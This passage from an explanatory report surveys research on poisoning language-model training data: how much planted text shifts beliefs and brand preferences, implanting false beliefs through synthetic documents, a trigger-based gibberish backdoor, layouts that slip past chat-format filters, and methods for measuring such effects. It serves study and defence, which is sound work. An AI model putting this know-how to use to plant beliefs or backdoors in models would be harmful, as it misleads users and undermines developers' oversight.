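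Corpus size matters here too, although it isn't part of the mention-share rule. A thousand passages spread evenly through Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would be about 5.9 billion tokens apart, but in a corpus a hundredth of that size they would be 59 million apart. The threshold was estimated from invented facts and probably varies with how much related text the model sees between exposures. Larger batches, which let the model learn from more text at each step, slowed forgetting, and a model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion. Extra pretraining beforehand made no clear difference to the gain.

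Exact copies raised the log-probabilities more than paraphrases did at first, but the model also forgot them faster, and the two were about level 2,000 steps after the start. For a model that had read 500 billion tokens, $a$ (higher means faster forgetting) was 0.25 with copies and 0.21 with paraphrases when the test repeated a sentence from the passage, and 0.20 and 0.15 when the test combined several sentences. At 1.5 trillion tokens, however, the combined test favoured copies, with 0.16 against 0.19 for paraphrases. Paraphrasing had a clearer benefit for reworded facts, which the model learned almost as well as the original sentences, whereas copies left a gap between the two.

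### Recent text can outweigh older text

The mention-share rule gives a passage the same weight no matter when it appears in training. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested something closer to an update, in which a developer continues pretraining a finished model on new text. They used models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and 52 well-known facts, each paired with a plausible false version, such as Marseille for the capital of France. They wrote both versions in many styles and varied the fraction of false ones.

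| False versions in the new text | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, and up to about 64% |

The answers shifted in the direction the rule predicts, but further than it predicts. Pretraining must have included vastly more statements that Paris is the capital of France than the new text had statements about Marseille. If all of them had counted equally, the answers would hardly have moved, but when the new text had only false versions, a shift was visible after about 100,000 tokens. The new text contained nothing except these facts, so no ordinary text diluted its effect. A planted passage in a general web corpus would have much less influence.

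Churina and colleagues also found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although the rule predicts the opposite. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for names. During continued pretraining, models briefly learned new facts about names that had been frequent in the original corpus, but learned little or nothing about rare ones. This may be because the model already has a well-developed representation of a familiar name and can attach a new fact to it. The easiest name to shift may then be one that is common enough for the model to know but rarely mentioned in connection with the claim.

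The same study trained a one-billion-parameter model on one set of documents 100 times. The model's predictions of the text improved and then levelled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Better predictions of planted text are therefore weak evidence that a model will repeat the claim when asked about it.

### Beliefs that developers implant

Developers sometimes want a model to accept a false claim, for example to study how it behaves in a situation they can't stage. In April 2025 Rowan Wang and colleagues described a method for doing this, called synthetic document finetuning, on Anthropic's alignment blog. The developer writes a description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then generates thousands of documents from that world, such as news reports, textbook pages and academic papers, and the target model trains on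 them as it would on ordinary text. This is the closest experimental equivalent to a large campaign of planted text, though the developer has far more control than someone running such a campaign would.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then challenged the trained models in three ways. They told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They also had the models look for errors in a text that made the claim, and had another model argue against them for four turns.

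| Kind of false claim | Example | Result under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the original training data ended | Indonesia dropped its bid to join the BRICS group | Held |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Held |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often gave way |

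The top row makes the method look slightly more effective than it is, because the original model already found many of those claims plausible. The gravity claim failed in that the model recognised the false law as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it, even though it used the law to solve physics problems. Longer reasoning seldom helped a model recover the truth. A reasoning model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F wrote that 350°F is common advice, but still recommended 450°F.

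Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents. The models usually began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and the least plausible claims needed the most documents. The probability the original model gave a claim predicted fairly well how deeply the models would adopt it ($r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests).

The mention-share rule can't explain this, because lowering $p$ from 2% to almost nothing raises the number of planted mentions needed for a half share only from $0.96n$ to $n$. A better explanation is that $n$ leaves out most of the text that competes with the planted mentions. Every account of a planet's orbit supports the usual law of gravity, whether or not it states the law, while hardly any other text depends on which golf tour Dustin Johnson chose. In this respect, praise for a kettle is much more like the golf claim than the gravity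 claim.

Implanted claims can also stay shallow even with many documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to change how a model generalises from reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways. The researchers generated about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens, set in a world where people see reward hacking as helpful for AI safety. Training the model on these documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

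The method has side effects that could matter to a planter who wants to go unnoticed. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained only on the generated documents mentioned the implanted subject when answering distantly related questions, though mixing in web pages reduced this. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports that models trained this way also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that does not exist, though the models' scores on standard ability tests did not fall noticeably.

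Sutradhar and Roger wanted a more efficient method, in which one model would accept any claim placed in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim. The model often treated a new claim in its prompt as its own knowledge, but when a user questioned its answer twice, it retracted the answer more readily than a model trained on documents about that claim. Questioning seems less likely to make a model retract a claim it learned in training than one that appears only in its prompt.

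### Sources, style and disclaimers

Language models can learn to give more weight to reliable sources if their training data contains evidence of which sources are reliable. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on contradictory descriptions of chatbots from two named news sources, along with unsourced descriptions, most of which agreed with one of the two. The models learned to give that source's answers. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) proposed that ordinary training might produce the same tendency. *Formality is Favored* (2024) found that when training texts conflict, models also tend to adopt the version in more formal language.

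Apparent authority mattered much less in *Believe It or Not*. Slocum and colleagues attributed the claims in their documents to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody in particular, and found no clear difference in how firmly the models held them. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened some claims slightly. Agreement among the documents and direct statements of the claim mattered more than realism. The two sets of results are compatible because the generated documents all supported the same claims, so the model could not learn from them which sources were unreliable.

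Slocum and colleagues put a disclaimer at the top of every training document, stating that it was synthetic text meant to make a model believe something false, and in another version they also listed the false parts. The disclaimers reduced belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, even though the model easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked. When they instead trained the model on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true, it never repeated the claim once the instruction was removed. They suspect that such training changes how a model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

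If this carries over to pretraining, a label such as "sponsored" or "disputed" above a plausible claim probably gives little protection. Rewriting the claim itself works better. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on Facebook posts that falsely reported that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists over the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Police had in fact taken some form of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training on the false posts, the models generated 36 accounts of the fires, 15 of which stated that there had been arson arrests. The number was 3 after training on corrected versions of the same posts, and 1 after training on unrelated text. These numbers are small, and results varied widely among the three models trained on the false posts, with 2, 5 and 8 such statements in 12 accounts each.

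A language model may pick up the tone of its training text as well as the content. In a small informal test, Strange Loop Canon's *Poisoned prose* used a language model to rewrite news items with a personality trait such as paranoia, and reported that another model trained on them shifted slightly toward that trait. The test measured the model's internal activity, so it's unclear whether a user would notice the shift.

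### From one wording to another

Planted text can affect a model's answer only if the question brings out what the model learned from that text. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that pretraining on "A robin is a bird" did not make models more likely to state that robins can fly, although models could infer this when the sentence was in the prompt. Frequency also matters when a question reverses a fact. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* found no significant asymmetry between a fact and its reverse when both names in the fact were common. That result does not cover a brand name that is rare compared with the word "reliable", so planted text that starts with the brand may have little effect when someone asks which kettles are reliable.

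A model applies a claim more widely when the documents stating it are varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only the number of different prompts used to generate them. Varied documents and paraphrases of a single text gave much the same results on direct questions, but variety made a large difference when the model had to apply the claim, for instance by estimating a bakery's maintenance budget from the temperature of its ovens. English documents also changed answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean to the same degree. Churina and colleagues, who used smaller models and shorter texts, found that claims transferred imperfectly between languages.

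A user's prompt may also contain information that contradicts what the model learned. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), models give the memorised answer more often when the subject appears frequently in the training data, though the effect varies between models. Rewording the question or adding unrelated prose can also substantially change how often they give the memorised answer.

The largest gap is between results on direct tests of a fact and results on tasks that depend on it. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements about capitals, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, with 1,000 statements for each country. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. The researchers then had a fixed program choose a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the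 capital was among four named cities. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. It could correct one wrong answer out of seven, which hid some of the damage, but the increase was still only moderate when the researchers removed that correction.

The training also shifted some associations without changing the model's answer to a direct question. With 500 statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital for nearly half of the countries tested, but the true capital's lead over the false one fell from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token. Those countries accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the program's choice changed from the true capital to the false one.

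In the bushfire experiment, some models stopped producing the figure of 183 but still generated the claim that police had arrested people for arson. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, the misleading wording led to this false claim even with the correct figure of 24. Ten of the twelve test prompts did not mention arson, and they produced 13 of the 15 false claims. Testing only with questions about how many people police had charged would have missed most of the effect.

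## How do researchers judge whether poisoning succeeded?

As the bushfire results show, whether poisoning "worked" depends on the test. People who report a success may mean any of four things:

- The planted text was in the training corpus.
- The model memorised the text and can reproduce parts of it.
- The text moved the model's probabilities.
- The text changed the answers that users read.

A passage in the corpus may have no lasting effect, because models forget much of what appears only once in their training data. A campaign that words its claim a thousand different ways may shift the model's probabilities even though the model can't recite any of the wordings. A model may also recite a famous hoax word for word and then identify it as a hoax. And a shift in probabilities may not change the model's answer if "popular" is still the most likely word after a kettle's name.

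In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues tested separately whether Chinese state media text appeared in a corpus, whether models had memorised it and whether it changed their answers. They searched an open corpus for documents that shared runs of five words with state media, and checked whether commercial models could finish distinctive phrases from those media. They then trained an open model further on state media articles to see whether its answers changed, and compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and in English. Only the training experiment controlled what a model was trained on. Outsiders can't inspect commercial models' training corpora, so the case about those models depends on all the steps together.

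### Neighbour rank and cosine similarity

For word vectors, cosine similarity measures how close the target phrase $t$ is to a desired neighbour $w$. Neighbour rank counts how many other words $v$ are closer:

$$\text{rank}(t)=1+\#\{v:\cos(v,w)>\cos(t,w)\}$$

In *Humpty Dumpty*, Schuster and colleagues reported the median rank, the average rise in cosine similarity, and how many of their 100 words reached the top ten. The same attack can look strong on one measure and weak on another. When the added text only put the two words side by side, the average similarity in skip-gram vectors rose by 0.34, but the median rank was 1,079 and only seven words reached the top ten. Text that instead changed the surrounding words raised the average similarity by 0.50 and got 35 words into the top ten.

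Cosine similarity also depends on how common a word is. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, shuffled all the words of Wikipedia into random order, which destroyed every real association. Common words still had similar vectors after training on the shuffled text. In a second experiment, they deleted sentences containing "he" to cut its count from about 12 million to 10,000, then compared how close other words were to "she" and to "he". With "he" this rare, GloVe scored "war" and "battle" as more female than "hostess".

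Planted text always makes its target phrase more common, so some of the shift in the model's associations may come from the phrase's frequency rather than from what the text says about it. Training a comparison model on a corpus with the same number of neutral mentions added would show how much.

Neighbour lists also change by chance. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec three times on the same newspaper articles about the arts, changing only the random starting values. On average, two runs shared only four of the ten nearest neighbours of "international". The corpus had only about 28,000 sentences, so vectors trained on all of Wikipedia are probably steadier. Chance can't plausibly explain a jump from 192,000th place to 2nd, but it could easily explain one from 14th to 9th.

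### Paired log-likelihood

The name-swap test of a language model's preferences compares two answers to a question $q$: $r_t$, which favours the target, and $r_c$, which has the names swapped. The margin is

$$M=\log P(r_t\mid q)-\log P(r_c\mid q)$$

The pair counts as a success if $M>0$, and the model's score is the percentage of successful pairs. Suppose the question is whether Tarnwick or Oskell makes more reliable kettles. The table gives invented log-probabilities for each part of the two answers.

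| Part of the answer | Clean model, Tarnwick favoured | Clean model, Oskell favoured | Poisoned model, Tarnwick favoured | Poisoned model, Oskell favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| "makes more reliable kettles than" | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.7 |
| Second name | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Total | −3.8 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −3.9 |

The margin is −0.2 for the clean model and +0.7 for the poisoned one, so the pair changes from a failure to a success. The poisoned model assigns the sentence that favours Tarnwick about twice the probability of its reverse ($e^{0.7}\approx2.0$).

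This test takes little compute, needs no judge and can detect shifts too small to change an answer. The swap also removes two common distortions. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a grammar test for Romanian, points out that adding up log-probabilities penalises longer sentences. Rare words lower the total too. One standard correction subtracts the log-probability expected from the words' frequencies alone, then divides by the sentence's length. It makes little difference when both sentences contain the same words, but it is needed when comparing "Tarnwick kettles rarely leak" with "Oskell kettles often break down".

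The score counts only whether the margin is positive, so a pair that moves from −3.0 to −0.1 adds nothing, while one that moves from −0.1 to +0.1 adds a full success. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), another grammar test, reports the margin as well as the count, and poisoning experiments would be easier to interpret if they did the same.

### Why a clean model need not score 50%

A sentence's probability reflects more than the preference under test, so 50% does not necessarily mean "no preference", and a higher figure is not necessarily a sign of poisoning. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats the probability as depending on both how likely the message is and whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. A good model gives "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", because people write about someone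 called Cordelia less often. Swapping two brand names also changes the message, so a clean model may give one version a higher probability because it has learned a real difference in reputation, or only because writers tend to put the better-known brand first.

If the margins vary across questions with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, roughly in a bell curve, the expected score is

$$\text{score}=\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$$

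where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mean of only a tenth of a standard deviation gives 54%, and half a standard deviation gives 69%. The clean models that Graf and colleagues trained scored between 51.3% and 56.5%.

The choice of targets also affects how clean models score. Zhang and colleagues picked the product to favour in each pair at random, so clean models' existing preferences should roughly cancel over many pairs. For factual comparisons, they always favoured the false answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, so an accurate clean model should score well below 50%.

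A score means little without the clean model's score as a baseline, and even the change from that baseline is hard to compare between models that start at different levels. For example, raising every margin by half a standard deviation would move one model's score from 50% to 69%, but another's from 84% to only 93%.

### Perplexity on held-out text

Researchers can also check whether training on planted text makes a model better at predicting similar text it has not seen. They measure this with perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) trained one copy of a small Llama model on Wikipedia passages written by animal-welfare volunteers and another on unrelated Wikipedia text. On animal-welfare text, the first copy had a perplexity of 8.4, compared with 12.4 for the second and 11.9 for the original model.

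Training therefore made each token of that text about 1.4 times as probable as before, on average ($11.9/8.4$). This increase shows that the model learned something about the subject, but it doesn't show what attitude the model learned. A model trained on praise of Tarnwick would also get better at predicting complaints about Tarnwick, because both use the brand's name and words about kettles. A fairer comparison would use text that takes the opposite view of the same subject. Brazilek and colleagues similarly leave for later work whether the volunteers' framing mattered or any text on animal welfare would have had the same effect.

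An important shift can also leave perplexity almost unchanged. Suppose the probability of "reliable" in a 100-token passage triples from 0.04 to 0.12 and nothing else changes. The average log-probability rises by $(\log 3)/100\approx0.011$, so a perplexity of 12.00 falls only to 11.87.

In their gibberish experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a separate model to measure the perplexity of the poisoned model's output, and counted anything above 100 as gibberish. This test can detect a backdoor that produces random characters, but not one that produces fluent praise.

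### Free answers

The most direct test is to ask the model ordinary questions and score its answers. Waight and colleagues had nine people compare answers in a blinded test. Experiments with thousands of answers usually use another language model to score them. Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet decide whether each answer better fit the false claim or the true one, and excluded ambiguous answers.

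Excluding responses in which a model declines to answer can hide the effect of poisoning. On questions about events after its training data ended, the original model declined to answer about half the time, while the model trained on false claims declined 20% of the time. If both had given the false version in 60% of the questions they did answer, their scores would have been identical, even though users would have seen the false version in about 30% of the original model's responses and 48% of the other model's.

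A judge model's mistakes usually make a shift look smaller. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of the answers that favour Tarnwick but wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the true share of favourable answers rises from 20% to 30%, the measured share rises only from 26% to 34%. The judge may also have been trained on the same web text as the model it is judging, so it could label planted praise as neutral. Having people score a sample of the same answers would reveal both problems.

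The probability test takes less work, but it may not predict these scores. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of test for a different behaviour, using the wrong pronoun for a person. It adapted three datasets so that each could test six models in both ways, by finding which pronoun made a fixed sentence most probable and by letting the model continue the text freely. The two methods disagreed on 20.2% of the items. Their agreement on the rest is weak evidence that one predicts the other, because two tests that a model usually passes will often agree by chance. On one dataset, the correlation between the two methods was close to zero for most models and pronouns. One reason is that a model may never write anything like the fixed sentence.

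Subramonian and colleagues also had people read 2,400 of the generated texts. The automatic scoring used only the first pronoun, so it missed texts with no pronouns. An answer about kettles could similarly omit Tarnwick, or recommend it only to people who don't mind the noise.

Researchers need several free answers to each question because the model draws words at random, so its answers vary from one attempt to the next. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), the same models' scores on mathematics tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across repeated runs. One of those tests had only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raised the score by about three points.

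Some researchers want to know whether a model has accepted a claim or is only repeating it. Sutradhar and Roger argue that behaviour alone can't show which, so they also translated the activity in the model's middle layers into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the translation while the model wrote. In another experiment they rewarded the model for answers that their judge would count as belief, which they warn made the judge's scores harder to trust. A developer who trained a model to pass a particular test for planted associations would have the same problem.

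### Completing a known passage

If a model can finish a distinctive passage from its opening words, it probably saw that passage in training. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of phrases from state media and counted how often the models produced the rest. This test requires no access to the training corpus or the model's probabilities, so it is one of the few that outsiders can run on a commercial model.

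Completing a phrase correctly is weak evidence of memorisation unless the phrase is hard to guess. Almost any model can finish "The kettle is on the". Waight and colleagues compared completion rates for state media phrases with those for general web phrases from an open corpus, which shows whether the models had memorised state media more or less than ordinary web text. Testing the models on new, unpublished passages in the same style would show how many completions were guesses. The test also can't identify which website a model learned a passage from, since other sites may have quoted it.

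A model's failure to complete a passage is weak evidence that the passage was missing from its training data, because models memorise only a small part of that data. The test is least useful when a campaign repeats a message in many different wordings, which generated text makes easy. If a thousand paragraphs each praise Tarnwick in different words, the model may learn to describe Tarnwick favourably without being able to continue any of the paragraphs.

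### Training-data attribution

Attribution methods estimate how much a particular document contributed to an answer. One approach, gradient similarity, asks whether training on the document would push the model in the same direction as training on the answer. The gradient of a text's loss, $g$, is a list of how that loss would change with each of the model's parameters. One training step on a document $d$ changes the parameters by $-\eta g_d$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The loss on a question and its answer, $q$, then changes by about

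$$\Delta L_q\approx-\eta\,g_q\cdot g_d$$

The more closely the two gradients align, the more a training step on the document improves the model's prediction of the answer. For each of 170 questions, Brazilek and colleagues used this method to rank 72 Wikipedia passages, half of them about animal welfare.

Gradient similarity is limited as evidence of poisoning because researchers can calculate it for any document, including one the model never trained on. A high score shows that the document would be relevant, but not that it contributed. The ranking also covers only the documents that the researchers supply, so a passage's ranking first among 72 doesn't show how it compares with the trillions of other tokens that shaped the model.

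Counterfactual influence is closer to what people usually mean by a contribution. It is the difference that removing the document would make:

$$I(d)=L_q(\text{trained without }d)-L_q(\text{trained with }d)$$

A positive value means the document helped the model predict the answer. Retraining a model once for every document would take far too much computation, so Brazilek and colleagues used MAGIC, a method that estimates the difference by working backwards through every step of a training run. They could do this only for a run of their own, in which they trained a one-billion-parameter model further on 236 documents. The result is good evidence about that run, but it doesn't measure the effect of the same passages in the original pretraining. Brazilek and colleagues also note that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot tells people.

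Removing one document at a time can make a large campaign look harmless. By the mention-share rule, adding 960 planted mentions to 1,000 clean ones raises a claim's share from 2% to 50%. Removing one planted mention lowers the share by less than 0.03 points, and 960 such effects add up to about 24 points, half of the actual 48-point increase. Because the planted mentions partly substitute for one another, researchers have to remove all of them together to measure the campaign's influence.

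### The controls

The clean baseline must be the same size as the poisoned model because the scores of unpoisoned models also vary with size. Ideally, researchers would also train the baseline on neutral text about the target phrase. Otherwise, the comparison can't separate the effect of praising the phrase from the effect of mentioning it more often.

Researchers test a poisoned model on wordings left out of its training data to see whether it learned more than the sentences it saw. Graf and colleagues trained on 40 of their 60 texts for each pair of companies and tested on the other 20. Zhang and colleagues generated 50 questions for each comparison and kept 10 for testing. In both studies, the test sentences closely resemble the training ones, with the same names in the same "better than" construction. Success therefore shows that a preference extends to new reasons for it, but not that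 it extends to new kinds of question. Graf and colleagues also tested each base model in the same layout as its planted text, which probably made the effect easier to detect.

Researchers can check whether the change is specific to the targeted topic by asking unrelated questions about the same entity. Brazilek and colleagues asked 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 on other topics, such as how many stores a supermarket chain has. The volunteers' passages ranked unusually high only for the welfare questions. If they had ranked high for both, the most likely explanation would have been that they were longer, were better written, or mentioned the company more often.

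Repeating a training run with several random seeds shows how much of the result is due to chance. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the documents. *PolyPythias* (2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of small models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found them largely consistent, with a few outliers. Small effects can still depend on the seed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), one change to the training data shifted scores on a test of sentence pairs by between −0.3 and +0.9 points across three seeds, while the baseline itself varied by 1.6 points, so a single seed could have shown either a small harm or a small benefit.

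Researchers can also compare two models that should not differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, on two samples from the same model. The equivalent for poisoning would be to measure the "shift" between two clean models trained with different seeds, which would show how large a result noise can produce.

Researchers can test a model before post-training to see what it learned in pretraining, or afterward to see whether the effect remains in the version users normally talk to. Zhang and colleagues took their main measurements after post-training, comparing poisoned models with clean ones that had been through the same stages.

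Retrieval must be off in any test of what a model learned in training. A chatbot with web search can read a planted page while it answers, and its reply then shows only that it found the page. Outsiders can't always tell whether a commercial service is searching. If the answer changes within days of the page going online and the model hasn't changed, retrieval is the likely cause.

### How many test pairs are enough?

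If the pairs are independent and a model's true score is $p$, the standard error of its score on $n$ pairs is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true score. The table assumes a true score of 50%. Its last column treats the two models' scores as independent.

| Test pairs | Standard error | Usual range of scores | Standard error of the difference between two models |
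|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 28–72% | 15.8 points |
| 60 | 6.5 points | 37–63% | 9.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 47–53% | 2.2 points |

Graf and colleagues used 20 test pairs for each of three pairs of companies, 60 in all. The smallest shift they found in a base model was three points, which is fewer than two of the 60 test pairs. Distinguishing a shift that small from chance by this method would take about 2,200 test pairs.

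Comparing the two models pair by pair measures the shift more precisely, because some questions favour the target in any model and the comparison cancels out that shared effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formulas. For example, if 8 of 60 pairs change in the target's favour after poisoning and 3 change against it, the shift is 8.3 points. Its standard error is 5.4 points, down from 9.1 without pairing, but the result is still inconclusive.

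The calculation is too optimistic if the pairs are not independent, and 20 questions about Boeing and Airbus are not. A model that favours Boeing will tend to do so in all of them. With $k$ questions per pair of companies and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(k-1)\rho$. For $k=20$ and a correlation of just 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so 60 questions provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. Adding companies would help more than adding questions about the same ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

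Averaging over several training runs changes the calculation again. The clean score of 55.3% that Graf and colleagues report for their smallest base model isn't a whole number of sixtieths, which suggests that it averages more than 60 outcomes. If $R$ runs all answer the same $n$ questions, then roughly

$$\text{SE}^2\approx\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nR}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance between questions, $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between runs, and $\sigma_e^2$ the remaining noise. More runs shrink only the last two terms. With 60 questions and invented variances of 0.15, 0.0009 and 0.10, one run gives a standard error of 7.1 points and five runs give 5.5. However many runs there are, it can't fall below 5.0 without more questions.

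A large test has the opposite weakness if it covers only one training run, because its sampling error doesn't include the variation between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a test of 1,000 questions, for which the usual sampling error was ±3.4 points, and found that the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

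## How far has planted text moved models in controlled experiments?

Comparing a poisoned model with its clean baseline requires pretraining both. This is expensive, so few teams have done it, and only with models that are small by commercial standards. Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, and one of their four attacks concerned ordinary names and facts.

### Products and facts in models of up to 7 billion parameters

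Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, the smallest with 604 million parameters, on 100 billion tokens each from Dolma, an open corpus. For the belief manipulation attack, 0.1% of those tokens (100 million) were planted text. It covered 50 product comparisons, such as favoring Netflix over Amazon Prime Video, and 50 false comparisons of fact, such as the hippopotamus being heavier than the elephant. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers, and the planted text included 40 exchanges per comparison.

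The 100 comparisons appear to have shared one budget, which would leave about a million tokens for each. If an exchange takes about 50 tokens, the models were trained on each one around 500 times. A campaign with its own language model could produce much more varied text.

The researchers formatted the planted text as chats between a user and an assistant because they wanted its effect to survive post-training. They assumed that an attacker would not know which chat layout the developer would use, so they copied the layouts of five other models. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained them to give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones.

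After both steps, the poisoned models still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues published the increases without exact figures, in a bar chart whose scale ends at 25 percentage points. They saw no clear relation between model size and the size of the shift.

Besides these probability scores, the paper includes a few of the models' free-form answers. After post-training, the 7-billion-parameter model generated an answer that Texas is not larger than California, giving their areas as 121,500 and 126,500 square miles. The correct figures are about 269,000 and 164,000. A planted belief can therefore appear in the text a user reads, but one chosen example doesn't show how often this happens.

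The gibberish backdoor had a much stronger effect. With the trigger in the prompt, poisoned models produced gibberish up to 100% of the time, and the backdoor survived post-training even when planted text was only 0.001% of the corpus. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but one would expect such a difference because a trigger string has no other use in the corpus, whereas the web already contains a lot of text about elephants and Netflix. Zhang and colleagues tried lower shares only for the backdoor, so their work doesn't show how little text would shift a belief.

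It is also uncertain whether anyone could reach 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is practical, citing an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for one of its public snapshots. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the original OLMo corpus, so altering 6.5% of it would affect a little under 0.3% of the corpus. In the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, however, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply only 0.04% of tokens, so the same attack would affect less than 0.003%. Results at much lower shares are therefore more informative about what an outsider could do.

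### Three pairs of companies at lower shares

Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 corpus. Planted text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of each poisoned model's training tokens. It covered a single pair of companies per model, favouring Boeing over Airbus, Citroën over Renault, or Pfizer over Moderna. Training used about 40 tokens per parameter, or about 52 billion tokens for the largest model, of which roughly 52 million, 5.2 million or 520,000 were planted.

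The researchers formatted the planted text as a chat. They scored each base model and then instruction-tuned it, using supervised fine-tuning on chat and safety examples that contained no planted text. The table shows the change in score from a clean model of the same size at the same stage, in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs of companies.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
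|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Planted text moved the 1.3-billion-parameter base model by 11.2 points at the lowest share, 18.7 points at 0.01% and 19.0 points at 0.1%. The tenfold increase from 0.01% to 0.1% added only 0.3 points, compared with 9.1 points in the smallest model.

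At the lowest share, the shift grew steadily with model size. The larger models also read more planted text, so this trend does not show that larger base models are easier to poison. At 0.001%, the smallest model read about 26,000 planted tokens and the largest read twenty times as many.

The plateau at about 20 points is probably related to repetition. Each experiment drew on only 40 short texts. At about 50 tokens each, every text would have to appear some 26,000 times to fill 52 million tokens, and by then a model can learn very little from another copy. Even so, the largest model preferred the company the planter didn't want it to prefer in more than a quarter of the held-out comparisons. Perhaps the preference it learned was partly tied to the reasons and wordings in those 40 texts, and so carried over only in part to new ones.

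Developers can easily filter out text labelled as a chat between "User" and "Assistant", so Graf and colleagues also tried plainer layouts at the 0.1% share. One used the labels "Q" and "A", and another was an unlabelled question and answer. The base models shifted by 17 to 21 points with every layout at every size, so planted text does not have to look like a chat to change a base model.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect. The largest model ended 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points above its clean counterpart. At the highest share, it kept about 14% of its original shift, and the smallest model kept about 40%. Shifts of two or three points are too small to distinguish from chance with 60 test questions. All fifteen results for tuned models in the table are positive, which suggests that some effect may remain, but this is weaker evidence than fifteen independent results would be because the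 models answered the same questions and models of one size share a clean baseline.

### Why instruction tuning removed so much

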